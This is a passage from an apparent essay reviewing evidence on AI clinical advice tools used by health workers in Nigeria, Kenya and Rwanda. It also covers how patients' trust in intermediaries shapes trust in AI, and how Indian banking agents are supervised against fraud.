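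The physicians ordered the blood test for only four of the 49 patients with anaemia, no more than the health workers had. The physicians' plans are therefore an imperfect standard, and some of what they counted as errors may have been reasonable alternatives.

### Which advice the health workers followed

The AI made 3.8 recommendations per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used another model, GPT-5, to classify them. About 53 percent would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35 percent would have moved it further away, and the rest were unclear. The health workers followed about a third of all recommendations. Dividing the average counts in the paper gives these rates:

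| Type of recommendation | Followed if it moved the plan closer to the physician's | Followed if it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All | 37% | 34% |

The overall difference is only 4 percentage points, compared with 26 for the ASHAs who judged deliberately wrong advice on clear-cut questions. The comparison is rough, because a recommendation that departs from the physician's plan isn't necessarily wrong. Despite the small overall difference, the health workers were fairly good at telling good suggestions from bad ones when these concerned prescriptions and advice, but they could hardly do so for tests. The AI also did worst on tests, where more than half of its suggestions moved the plan away from the physician's.

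Even for prescriptions, the net gain was small. For every 100 patients, the health workers accepted about 25 changes that brought their plans closer to the physicians' and 15 that moved them further away. The original plans differed from the physicians' by about 270 items per 100 patients, so a net gain of ten would be hard to notice.

In one case, the AI advised making sure a malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The health worker mistakenly deleted the test from the plan and kept the malaria medicine. The patient did have malaria, so the treatment would have been right, but only by luck.

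Incomplete notes explain part of the AI's poor performance, but they were not the main problem. If an intermediary doesn't ask about a symptom, it is missing from the notes and the AI can't take it into account. When the researchers replaced the health workers' observations with the physicians', the AI made better suggestions about tests, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's.

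### An AI that checks the clinician

Penda Health, a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi, reverses the usual direction of oversight by using an AI tool, AI Consult, to review health workers' work. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and work without a doctor in the room. When an officer finishes a part of the patient's record, AI Consult sends it to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green mark means the model found no problem, and a yellow one offers advice the officer can open. A red alert stays on the screen until the officer acknowledges it, but the officer can then continue without changing anything.

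The AI can therefore provide only partial oversight, because it can judge what the officer types but can't see the patient or overrule a decision.

In an earlier version, officers had to click a button to get advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from 2024 in which officers had used that version. The AI gave actively harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8 percent), and in 67 of those visits the advice appeared in the officer's final notes. In 118 visits, officers completely removed a risk that had been in their original notes. By this count, the tool prevented more danger than it added, but not by a wide margin.

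Penda's own staff had earlier checked 100 randomly chosen cases and found no unsafe advice. They should have found about eight cases at the rate in the later review. That gap is too large to be chance, so the two groups probably had different standards for what counts as harmful.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda gave the current version to half its officers early in 2025. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits with and without it. A panel of 108 physicians read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers had a month to get used to the tool, and from March those who had it made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those who didn't. Diagnostic errors occurred in about 29 percent of visits with the tool and 35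 percent without it, and treatment errors in about 49 percent with it and 57 percent without it.

These are large effects, but they may partly reflect better notes rather than better care. By the end of the study, officers with the tool wrote notes with a median length of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. Treatment errors fell by 19 to 22 percent when language models graded the same notes, a larger fall than when physicians graded them. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because officers had learned to write notes that a language model would rate highly.

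Physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* suggests that unusually high error rates and a non-standard measure of diagnostic errors may have inflated the study's results. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Among patients who answered a follow-up call about a week after their visit, 3.8 percent of those whose officer had the AI tool said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60 percent of patients didn't answer the call.

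### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), then tested whether the tool helped patients. They randomly assigned 103 of Penda's officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after their visit. A panel of six family physicians decided which cases were treatment failures, such as symptoms that brought the patient back, an unplanned hospital visit, a missed diagnosis or a death.

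Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) whose officer had the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) whose officer did not. Without adjustment, the odds of failure were 8 percent higher with the AI (odds ratio 1.08), but in the main analysis, which was adjusted, they were 23 percent lower (odds ratio 0.77).

Agweyu and colleagues don't explain this reversal, but the likely cause is that the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the AI and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, perhaps because patients there are sicker, the AI group will look worse even if the AI helps. Two invented clinics show how this can happen:

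| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 1 of 100 (1.0%) | 9 of 600 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 31 of 1,100 (2.8%) | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients are at the clinic with more failures. The trial adjusts for differences between clinics and between individual officers, so its adjusted result is a better guide than the raw percentages.

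The result is still weak evidence of a benefit. The confidence interval runs from 45 percent lower odds of failure to 8 percent higher. With only 196 failures, or about 12 per clinic, any adjustment for clinics is imprecise. The estimates for individual clinics favoured the AI at 14 of the 16, but the statistical model pulls each estimate towards the overall average, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

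NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports the result as a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Before adjustment, there were slightly more failures with the AI, which a reader of the article could easily miss.

The trial was too small to detect anything but a very large benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2 percent to 1 percent. They say that failures were rarer than expected, but the rate without the AI was exactly the 2 percent they had assumed. The problem was their overly optimistic assumption that the AI's advice would halve that rate. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

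The notes improved in this trial too. The panel reviewed 2,000 visits and found that officers with the AI had about 70 percent higher odds of a better rating for their diagnosis and treatment plan. But the tool let officers copy its suggestions into the record, so the panel may sometimes have been grading the AI's writing.

More specific measures of care did not clearly improve. Among feverish patients, 42 percent received correct antibiotic treatment with the AI and 46 percent without it. Among patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 17 percent started treatment with the AI and 24 percent without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The AI group spent about $0.15 less per patient on antibiotics, which exceeded the $0.04 cost of running the model, but the researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance.

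Such a trial could also miss some benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until the tool prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. If she had sent him home, he might well have seemed fine two weeks later, and his treatment would have counted as a success in the trial.

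### A thousand red alerts

The panel in the Kenyan trial also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised a red alert. It rated 91.8 percent of the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2 percent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged that the officers' decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 716 cases.

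At least 484 of the unjustified decisions must have come from officers who followed the AI's advice partly or fully, even if all 232 who rejected it were wrong to do so. The 71.6 percent figure is therefore not the rate at which officers ignored good advice. Most likely, many did some of what the AI suggested and skipped the rest without a good reason.

The panel may have been too harsh, because it judged from records. An officer might know that the clinic has run out of a medicine or that the patient can't afford a test. In the 2025 study, one officer complained that the AI gave red alerts for injections even after the notes showed that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. A recommendation can also be "safe and appropriate" without being useful. Njeri told NPR that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time, though they were seldom wrong.

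Other evidence suggests that officers missed useful alerts. In the first month of the 2025 study, about 35 to 40 percent of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, and the share was only slightly lower for officers who could see the alerts than for those who couldn't. One patient who died was a baby with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The AI had repeatedly advised the officer to check the baby's breathing and give oxygen. Korom and colleagues couldn't establish whether the officer had seen the alerts, which the system did not yet display reliably.

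Penda then made the tool faster, appointed an experienced user at each clinic to help colleagues, and showed officers how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with others'. That rate fell to 20 percent, while it stayed at 40 percent among officers without the tool. Treatment errors had not clearly fallen in the first month, but they fell after these changes. How a clinic introduces an AI system may therefore matter as much as the system.

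Ranking officers by unresolved alerts is similar to setting targets for following AI advice, which could weaken an intermediary's judgement. Penda used coaching and recognition, which are milder than the threats India's kiosk operators faced. Even so, an officer who wants a better rank has a reason to satisfy the AI when it is wrong. Officers could also make the opposite mistake and trust a green mark too much. In the 2025 study, physicians found a treatment error in about a third of the visits where the AI's final mark for treatment was green.

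### Better answers than local clinicians

GPT-4o looked much better when researchers compared its written answers with those of doctors and nurses. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026), 101 community health workers in Rwanda recorded questions based on patients they might see. Five language models, local general practitioners and senior nurses answered them. Experts rated the answers to 506 questions on 11 measures, including missing information and understanding of the local context.

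All five models scored higher than the clinicians on the questions in English. The two best, Google's Gemini 2 Flash and GPT-4o, averaged about 4.5 out of 5. Gemini scored 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners on average. The models' scores fell by only 0.15 points when the researchers asked questions in Kinyarwanda, although that comparison excludes one model, Meditron-70B, which gave unusable answers. An AI answer cost less than half a cent, compared with $5.43 for a general practitioner's and $3.80 for a nurse's.

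The test favored the models in some ways. The raters seemed to prefer the models' long, structured answers to the clinicians' brief ones, and clinicians trailed the models most on completeness. A busy health worker might prefer the shorter answer. The researchers had also trained the health workers to include all the relevant details in their questions, and nurses still rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 questions for reasons such as missing information or poor audio. A real service would have to answer many of the rejected questions or ask for more detail.

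No patients received the advice tested in the Rwandan study. The study shows that a model can write a better answer than a local doctor when both get the same well-prepared question. The same model produced no detectable improvement in patients' health when Kenyan clinicians used it. These results are compatible because, for the model to improve health in Kenya, the clinician had to record the right facts, notice the advice and act on it, and the patient then had to recover faster than they would have without it.

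PATH, the non-profit organisation that sponsored the Kenyan trial, has begun two other studies that test more of these steps. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025) describes one in Rwanda, where health workers record their conversations with patients and a model uses the transcript to suggest a diagnosis, a treatment plan and whether to refer the patient. An expert panel assesses the suggestions, but the health workers never see them. The study can therefore test whether an AI gives good advice when it works directly from the conversation, but not whether health workers would follow the advice or whether patients would benefit. PATH expected results in September 2025.

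In Nigeria, 100 health workers can call a hotline from a basic mobile phone to ask AI questions. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) describes a plan to collect about 3,000 patient encounters and have medical experts read the transcripts the same day. If an answer is unsafe, an expert calls the health worker, who tries to reach the patient and correct the treatment. The trial mainly aims to learn whether the answers are safe and accurate and whether health workers find them useful. Because of the expert review, patients in the trial will also be safer than patients of a hotline without it.

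Funders have invested in AI for clinics before there is proof that patients benefit. According to The Borgen Project, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme in January 2026 to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics, starting in Rwanda. The announcement came months before the Kenyan trial appeared. The foundation, which funded that trial, has since joined two others in committing $60 million to research on AI in health, including how language models perform in clinics.

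### Would a newer model change the results?

GPT-4o was behind the best models when these results came out, and it is now several generations old. Korom and colleagues graded notes with o3 and GPT-4.1, two more capable OpenAI models that were released too late for Penda to use in the study, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5. The other models in the Rwandan comparison are about as old as GPT-4o. Abaluck and colleagues don't name the model that gave feedback in Kano, but they collected their data in the first half of 2025, so it was probably from the same generation.

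A better model could have made a large difference in Kano, where much of the advice was unhelpful. If all 3.8 recommendations per patient had been helpful and the health workers had still followed only 37 percent of them, they would have made about 1.4 helpful changes per patient, instead of 0.7 helpful changes and 0.4 unhelpful ones.

In Kenya the safety of the advice had less room to improve, since the panel already approved of more than 90% of it. A newer model might still help by raising fewer unnecessary alerts, which could make officers take the rest more seriously. But Penda had chosen GPT-4o partly for its speed, because officers can't use advice that arrives after they have told the patient what to do. A clinic that needs advice that quickly may not be able to use the most capable model.

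A model cannot respond to a symptom missing from its input. Recording the conversation, as in PATH's Rwandan study, would help with symptoms the patient mentions but the health worker leaves out of the notes. It would help less with signs that someone has to look or feel for.

### What satisfaction and good notes can miss

In 95 percent of visits, health workers in Kano reported that the AI had helped them provide better care, even though the physicians saw little improvement. The workers reported an AI error in only 0.5 percent of visits, but when they left the study, 56 percent of them agreed that its advice had contained errors. Abaluck and colleagues think they may have reported so few errors at the time because each report required an explanation. A deployer that relied on these reports would have concluded that the AI almost always helped and rarely made mistakes.

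Patients' satisfaction is no more reliable. In the Kenyan trial, patients in both groups gave a median score of 4 out of 5, which is unsurprising because they couldn't see the AI or judge the treatment. In the 2025 study, 12.3 percent of patients whose medicines were all appropriate later sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9 percent of those who had received an inappropriate medicine. Some patients probably wanted antibiotics they didn't need and were happier when they got them. An AI that prevents unnecessary prescriptions could therefore improve care but make patients less satisfied.

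Good notes have some value of their own, since the next clinician may rely on them. But notes can improve because the health worker examined the patient more carefully, or because the AI reminded her to write more, and a reviewer who has never met the patient can't easily tell which.

Health outcomes matter most, but they are hard to measure in primary care. In University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the Kenyan trial's researchers, points out that many patients have conditions that get better without much treatment. Even a real improvement in clinicians' reasoning may then change few outcomes, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit or a small amount of harm.

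Few health programmes could enrol 139,000 patients to settle the question, but many could copy parts of the Kano study on a smaller scale. A physician could re-examine a random sample of patients, and staff could test for a few common conditions whether or not the health worker had requested a test. Health workers in Kano were satisfied with the AI, but a simple count showed that it had raised the number of anaemic patients who got a blood test only from four to five, leaving 44 without one.

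## Why users trust the intermediary and what that does to trust in the AI

A patient who can't judge medical advice can still form a view of the person who gives it. She may have known the health worker for years, remember how earlier advice turned out, know what the neighbours think, or trust the ministry that sent the worker. These are sensible reasons to trust a person, but most of them are weak evidence that a chatbot's answer is right.

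### What a user has to go on

| What the user knows | What she can reasonably conclude | What she learns about an AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| She has known the worker for years. | The worker means well and probably won't deceive her. | Little, because an honest worker can pass on a wrong answer |
| The worker's earlier advice turned out well. | The worker is good at problems whose results become visible. | Something, if the worker still gets her answers in the same way |
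| The neighbours speak well of the worker. | The worker is reliable, polite and discreet. | Little, because the neighbours couldn't check the advice either |
| A ministry or clinic stands behind the worker. | Someone selected and trained her. | A good deal if the institution tests the AI, otherwise very little |

Past dealings are probably the best of these reasons for trust. If an ASHA promises that the side effects of an injection will pass, the patient finds out within months whether she was right. But a record built on the ASHA's own knowledge is poor evidence about a chatbot she started using last week. It may also lead a patient who remembers her old mistakes to reject advice that has since improved.

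People also tend to trust a source less after noticing its mistakes. Ramjee and colleagues found that some ASHAs considered their supervisors less credible than ASHABot because supervisors had given them wrong information before. One ASHA who wasn't satisfied with a doctor's guidance asked the chatbot to check it. Trusting someone less after catching her in an error is reasonable, but a source whose errors are hard to notice then gains credibility it may not deserve.

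The institution's name can also lead users to assume more checking than took place. ASHABot's welcome messages emphasised its partnership with Khushi Baby and Rajasthan's health ministry. Doctors had curated the documents the chatbot drew on, but nobody had approved its individual answers.

If a worker holds back answers she doubts, her approval is some evidence that an answer is right. Wadhwa and colleagues tested ASHAs on clear-cut questions and found that they accepted about 85 percent of right answers and 59 percent of wrong ones. Suppose an ASHA judges such questions equally well and passes on only the answers she would follow. If her chatbot is wrong 30 percent of the time, 77 percent of the answers that reach patients are right, compared with 70 percent without her screening. If the chatbot is wrong 3 percent of the time, her screening raises the share only from 97 to 98 percent. If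 the chatbot with the 30 percent error rate presented its advice as a colleague's story, her screening would lower the share from 70 to 66 percent.

The patient sees none of this. She hears the same familiar voice whether the worker has checked the answer or just read it out.

### How a familiar person makes a system acceptable

Raghunath and colleagues had to win farmers' trust for eKichabi v2, a phone directory of agricultural businesses in Tanzania that contained no AI. Farmers were wary of it because phone scams were becoming common in the area. During testing, one farmer asked what would happen if a transporter found through the directory came and committed murder.

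In a small pilot, the researchers recruited two mobile money agents in each of five villages and paid each about $4 to spend a month helping local households use the directory. The 31 pilot households were all less than fully comfortable with phone menus. Ten of them used the directory, compared with 44 of 371 such households in the main study that had no agent to help them. The researchers did not randomly assign households to the two groups. Only 27 percent of the pilot households met an agent in person, so the agents' text messages may explain part of the difference.

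Some households trusted the directory because they trusted the agent. Seventy percent of the agents had to answer questions about how to use the directory or whether it was trustworthy. Distrust of an intermediary can also carry over to a system. One agent found it hard to explain the programme because "people think that we are thieves".

The researchers added owners' names to the directory because people in the area know a business by its owner. This gave farmers a better reason to trust the directory. When farmers who tested it found a friend's or relative's business, they became more willing to believe the other entries. This inference was sound because the researchers had collected all the entries in the same way. An agent's good character would have been much weaker evidence that the phone numbers were right.

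The 33 girls and young women in Kenya who took part in workshops with Orii and colleagues trusted pharmacists in some ways and feared them in others. They tried a tablet app about contraception that did not use AI, which the researchers plan to put in private rooms at pharmacies. Those aged 15 to 17 wanted the pharmacist to confirm what the app had told them and explain the rest. The older participants already knew more and mainly wanted help choosing a method. Participants also found the app more credible because it included videos of health providers.

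Yet many participants tried hard to avoid talking to pharmacists. They described pharmacists who scolded them, announced their requests where other customers could hear, or told them they were too young for sex. Some girls rehearsed what they would say so they wouldn't cry, and some covered their faces with a hijab so nobody would recognise them. In a role play, a pharmacist asked a client about her religion and insisted on getting her boyfriend's contact details after she had refused to involve him.

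A girl can reasonably trust a pharmacist's knowledge of side effects and still doubt that he will keep her secret. But his knowledge may be weaker than she thinks. The ten pharmacy staff rated their confidence in advising young women at a median of 5 out of 5, although earlier research had found that pharmacy counselling in Kenya was sporadic and inaccurate. A reproductive health expert wrote the app's content, so a pharmacist whom a girl asks to confirm it may be less reliable than the app.

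### How workers gain authority from AI

Users' trust in the AI also carries over to the intermediary. In *It cannot do all of my work* (Okolo, Kamath and colleagues, 2021), 21 community health workers in Uttar Pradesh watched a video in which a health worker diagnoses a baby's pneumonia with a phone app. In one version the mother welcomes the app, and in the other she distrusts it. Thirteen workers saw the version with the distrustful mother, but the workers still expected that such an app would earn them respect and make their communities trust their work more.

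In *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value* (Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), the 35 workers interviewed had similar hopes for explanations of an AI's diagnosis. They photographed dolls that the researchers had coloured yellow to imitate jaundice, and a mock app returned a diagnosis with a picture that explained it. The workers struggled to understand these pictures but still wanted them, partly because they thought the pictures would make patients trust both the app and the worker more. Neither study asked patients whether this was true, although the two women in Salumbar who came for their injections after reading ASHABot's answer suggest that it sometimes is.

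Workers understandably want this help. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) describes how ASHAs in Rajasthan counsel hesitant families over repeated visits. If a family is refusing a vaccine because of a rumour, an answer on a screen may persuade them sooner and protect the child. But ASHAs also counsel women about sterilisation and contraception, where reluctance may not come from a mistaken belief. A woman who doesn't want the operation could find it harder to refuse if the AI's answer seems to support the health worker's advice.

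Agreement between worker and chatbot can also look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose each is right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. If the worker makes up her mind first and the chatbot then gives the same answer, that answer is right 94 percent of the time. If she reads the chatbot's answer and repeats it, the answer is right only 80 percent of the time. A patient who sees the worker nod at the screen can't tell whether she reached the answer herself or just accepted the chatbot's.

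### Trusted answers and right answers

Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, measured how AI help affects trust when readers don't know AI was used. In March 2024, 12 doctors, 12 nurses and 12 community health extension workers in Lagos, Nigeria, each answered 15 questions that local women had asked about pregnancy, newborns, family planning and sexually transmitted infections. They wrote one set of answers with their usual resources and then another with ChatGPT-3.5, for a total of 1,080.

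Eight women without medical training then compared 128 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair came from the same health worker, and the women didn't know who had written them or that ChatGPT had helped with one. They trusted the answer written with ChatGPT more in 60 percent of 1,024 judgements (95 percent confidence interval about 51 to 68 percent). This preference was strongest when the answers came from community health extension workers, at 70 percent, compared with 58 percent for doctors and 55 percent for nurses, though the result for nurses could be due to chance.

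The women may have been right to prefer these answers. Four clinicians, who also didn't know which answers had AI help, rated their accuracy. The median score was 4 out of 5 for both kinds, but the middle half of the scores ran from 4 to 5 with ChatGPT and from 3 to 4 without it. The answers with AI help also scored higher in a statistical model that allowed for differences between workers and raters.

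Even so, the two results don't show that the women could recognise accuracy. The answers written with ChatGPT were also 60 percent longer and scored higher for empathy and completeness, any of which could have made the women trust them more. If the women trusted the ChatGPT version just as often when it was the less accurate of the pair, their trust didn't depend on accuracy. Munnee and colleagues report the two panels' ratings separately, so we don't know whether the women did this.

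The pattern across professions is concerning. The extension workers gained the most trust from using ChatGPT, and they were also less likely than doctors and nurses to say they had disagreed with it. Before chatbots, a patient could learn something about a health worker's training from how fully and clearly she explained things, but with AI help a worker can now fully and clearly explain something she doesn't understand.

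The study also differed from a real consultation because the women read anonymous text and had no familiar person to trust. Six of the eight had university degrees, and all were members of mDoc, the health company that ran the study. ChatGPT-3.5 is several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they write well enough that patients may find the remaining mistakes no easier to spot.

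### Telling the user about the AI

Users often can't tell that AI was involved. According to TechTarget's *ChatGPT, Provider Responses Almost Indistinguishable to Patients*, researchers at New York University found that lay people could barely distinguish ChatGPT's answers to health questions from clinicians' answers. A patient who hears the answer from her health worker has even fewer clues, because the worker has reworded it.

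Telling people that AI was involved changes how they react. In 2024 Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde published two online experiments in *Nature Medicine* in which everyone read the same medical advice under different labels. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when it was labeled as coming from an AI, or from a doctor working with AI, than when it was labeled as coming from a doctor alone. In *JAMA Network Open* in 2025, Cavalier and colleagues reported that patients slightly preferred AI-drafted messages but were slightly less satisfied when told that AI had drafted them.

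In the *Nature Medicine* experiments, telling people that AI was involved lowered their trust in advice whose quality had not changed. A patient who can't assess the advice will probably trust right and wrong answers less, which protects her from some errors but also makes her miss some good advice. Disclosure could instead raise trust in places where AI has more prestige. If the health workers in Uttar Pradesh are right about their communities, telling a family there that AI was involved would make them more likely to follow the advice, whether or not it was right.

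Workers therefore have a motive to disclose their use of AI selectively. An ASHA whose patients are impressed by the chatbot will want to show them the screen, while a nurse whose patients dislike AI will be tempted not to mention it. A deployer that wants patients to know would need a rule requiring disclosure in both cases.

There are still good reasons to tell a user that the worker used AI, even if she can't check the answer. She may not want her symptoms sent to a technology company, and she can't object to something she doesn't know about. If she later sees a doctor, she can say where the advice came from. She can also avoid counting the worker and the chatbot as two separate opinions. For that purpose, it would help her more to hear "I looked this up and haven't checked it" or "the nurse agreed with this" than to hear only that the worker used AI.

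### Patient navigators in the United States

People in rich countries depend on intermediaries too. More than 25 million people in the United States speak English less than very well, and some rely on patient navigators, who interpret for them, go with them to appointments and help with forms and technology. In *Designing Beyond Language* (Huang, Saha and colleagues, 2025), 14 navigators who work with Spanish speakers discussed storyboards of patients using AI. The researchers didn't interview patients or watch anyone use the tools, so the findings are navigators' expectations, based on long experience with their clients.

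One navigator said clients treat both the doctor and the translator as authorities, nod throughout the appointment and leave without having understood. She has learned to step in and remind them of questions they told her beforehand. Most of the navigators had received wrong information or translations from AI in their own work, and they worried that clients wouldn't be able to spot such mistakes. One said AI translation really works only for people who speak both languages, because others can't tell when a word doesn't fit the context.

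A client's trust in a navigator can make advice more accurate, because people tell someone familiar things that the advice depends on. Some families share a bed with their baby but tell the doctor that they use a crib, because they know that is the expected answer. A navigator who knows the truth can ask the doctor what families should keep in mind if they do share a bed, and the doctor then gives advice they can use. An AI system that heard only what the family told the doctor would give advice for a baby in a crib. The client's trust is therefore useful even when it is not evidence that the answer is good.

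Trust also leads clients to share information they would otherwise keep to themselves. Many clients are undocumented immigrants or have undocumented relatives, and some won't get a driving licence for fear of being "in the system". Several navigators reassure clients that what they say is confidential, and one said she relies on the trust she has built with her clients to get the details she needs. All 14 navigators had used tools such as ChatGPT or Google Translate extensively in their work. A navigator who types a client's details into such a tool can't guarantee what the company will do with those details.

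In Rajasthan, ASHABot's developers used the health ministry's name to reassure ASHAs, but many of the navigators' clients would probably be alarmed to see a government's name on a chatbot.

### When trusting the person is a good rule

One navigator had clients who kept their money in a shoebox. She thought that people who don't trust banks or the government surely wouldn't ask an AI for help. But they might well accept the same AI's answer from her. They would then benefit from a system they would otherwise have avoided, and also be exposed to its mistakes.

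Suppose, to use invented figures, that a family would act on 40 percent of a chatbot's answers if they used it themselves and 90 percent if a trusted worker passed them on. Out of 1,000 answers, they act on 500 more because of her. If the chatbot is wrong 3 percent of the time, 485 of those are right and 15 are wrong, so the family is better off unless a wrong answer does, on average, more than 32 times as much harm as a right one does good. If the chatbot is wrong 20 percent of the time, 100 of the 500 are wrong, and that threshold falls to four times. This assumes that the worker passes on everything and that the family can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

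The calculation also assumes that ignoring the chatbot is harmless, which it often isn't. A medical student who works as a navigator described patients who stopped taking their blood pressure medicine after friends told them it caused dizziness. If the alternative is friends and social media, following a trained person's advice is a good rule even for people who can't check it, and it may be a better rule when the trained person has a good chatbot.

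But people learned this rule from workers who made their own separate mistakes. An ASHA who misunderstood something could mislead the roughly 1,000 people she served, whereas a wrong answer from a shared chatbot can reach the patients of every ASHA who asks the question. A villager who doubted one ASHA could also once get a useful second opinion from another. If both now consult the same chatbot, they may well agree even when it is wrong.

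## How intermediaries are supervised

A patient can't tell when two ASHAs are repeating the same wrong answer from one chatbot, but a supervisor who reads the answers sent to hundreds of ASHAs might. Supervisors can also call on experts, suspend an intermediary or switch off a system. But they rarely see what happens at the counter or in the home, so they rely on records, test visits and whatever people choose to report.

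### Vetting and monitoring agents

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) sets out India's current rules on AePS operators in *Aadhaar Enabled Payment System* (2025), directions it issued on 27 June 2025 that took effect on 1 January 2026. RBI had announced the directions in February 2024 and published a draft that July, according to its press release, *RBI issues directions on due diligence of Aadhaar Enabled Payment System* (2025).

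The operator's bank must check his identity as thoroughly as it would a new customer's, although it can reuse an earlier check if it vetted him as a business correspondent. If he goes three months without a transaction, it must check him again before he can resume. It must also monitor his transactions continuously, taking account of his location and the number and speed of his transactions, and update its limits as fraud changes.

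Vetting can keep out a known fraudster who applies under his own name. The three-month rule should make unused logins harder to sell. Neither measure does much to stop an operator with a clean record who starts stealing after a bad month.

Location limits work against a different fraud, in which somebody buys a login to use elsewhere. If the bank blocks a device outside its assigned area, the buyer can't easily use the login in another district. But such a limit would probably not have protected Radha, whose money was withdrawn in Hardoi while she was at Kiran's kiosk, because Gautam seems to have used his own terminal. Her bank was better placed to notice, since it had to answer the balance check at one kiosk and approve the withdrawal at another 400 km away. RBI's directions make the operator's bank responsible for monitoring, and that bank may see only one of the two transactions.

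Anomaly detection, which flags unusual patterns in the records, can't detect a single theft that looks like a normal withdrawal, but it may detect repeated thefts by the same operator. An operator who regularly tells customers, falsely, that a withdrawal has failed will leave many pairs of identical withdrawals, minutes apart. Some pairs are innocent, because the cap on fees rewards operators for splitting large withdrawals. Pairs totalling less than Rs 3,000 are more suspicious, because splitting a sum that small earns the operator nothing extra. The bank could phone the customers who made these withdrawals and ask how much cash they received.

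### Test visits and customers' reports

Mystery shoppers observe what the records leave out, as Annan's auditors did in Ghana. The method suits misconduct that happens often. An agent who overcharges on 22 percent of transactions has a 47 percent chance (0.78³) of behaving honestly on three test visits in a row, and an 8 percent chance on ten. An operator who steals from one customer in a hundred would pass ten visits 90 percent of the time.

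A dishonest operator would do better by choosing his victims, and he would not try to cheat a shopper who reads the receipt. A bank that uses mystery shoppers to check on operators would therefore need shoppers who resemble the customers most at risk.

Health researchers use a similar method, sending trained actors with the same invented symptoms to different clinics. The method could show how a worker rephrases a chatbot's answer, which logs don't record. It would be hard to use with ASHAs, who visit people at home and know most of the thousand or so they serve.

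Customers can report prices, which gives a provider far more observations than it could afford to collect with paid shoppers. In a Ghanaian trial, customers can send in photographs of agents' price posters. Reports of what people paid would be more useful, but agents could ask friends to send flattering ones, and customers can report only what they noticed. AePS customers who don't know how much left their accounts couldn't report what they paid.

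### What RBI's rules have achieved

Nobody has shown that the 2026 directions reduced fraud. The latest official count covers the year to March 2026, which includes only three months after the rules took effect. Changes in how banks classify fraud also make the yearly figures hard to compare.

The rules have not obviously driven customers away. According to Business Standard, AePS handled 99.9 million transactions in August 2026, close to the previous financial year's monthly average of 101 million. The newspaper also reports that the stricter checks have raised costs for banks and service providers.

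In April the Reserve Bank of India (2026) proposed wider rules for business correspondents, with a start date of 1 July. Business Standard still called them a draft in November. They would divide operators into two groups:

| | Banking outlet | Banking touchpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Services | Accounts, deposits, loans, insurance sales and more | Small cash transactions and remittances |
| Hours | At least four a day, five days a week | Flexible |
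| Pay | Fixed and variable | Variable only |
| Supervision | Compulsory visits by bank officials | Remote monitoring allowed |

Touchpoint operators, who would have no fixed pay, might therefore never meet a supervisor. The limit on their transactions would reduce how much they could steal at once, but remote monitoring is worst at catching small thefts from regular customers.

Parts of the draft address problems in the network. Operators would have to display fees and the ombudsman's contact details. Penalties against them would have to be fair and "non-exploitative", and the bank would be liable for their actions. Part of their variable pay would depend on customer satisfaction, which may reward politeness more than honesty, since a customer who doesn't know she was cheated can still be satisfied. The draft also sets no limit on the insurance targets that led operators to enrol people without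 consent.

Compulsory visits to each of these agents once a year would take only about 1,200 officials. India has around 1.2 million agents, according to Business Standard's *Last-mile banking network is struggling amid rising costs, low commissions* (2026), and an official who made four visits a day for 250 days could see 1,000 of them. But operators would recognise an official and behave well during the visit. Officials would achieve more by spending the visits talking to customers, which the draft also requires.

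### ASHABot and the questions it can't answer

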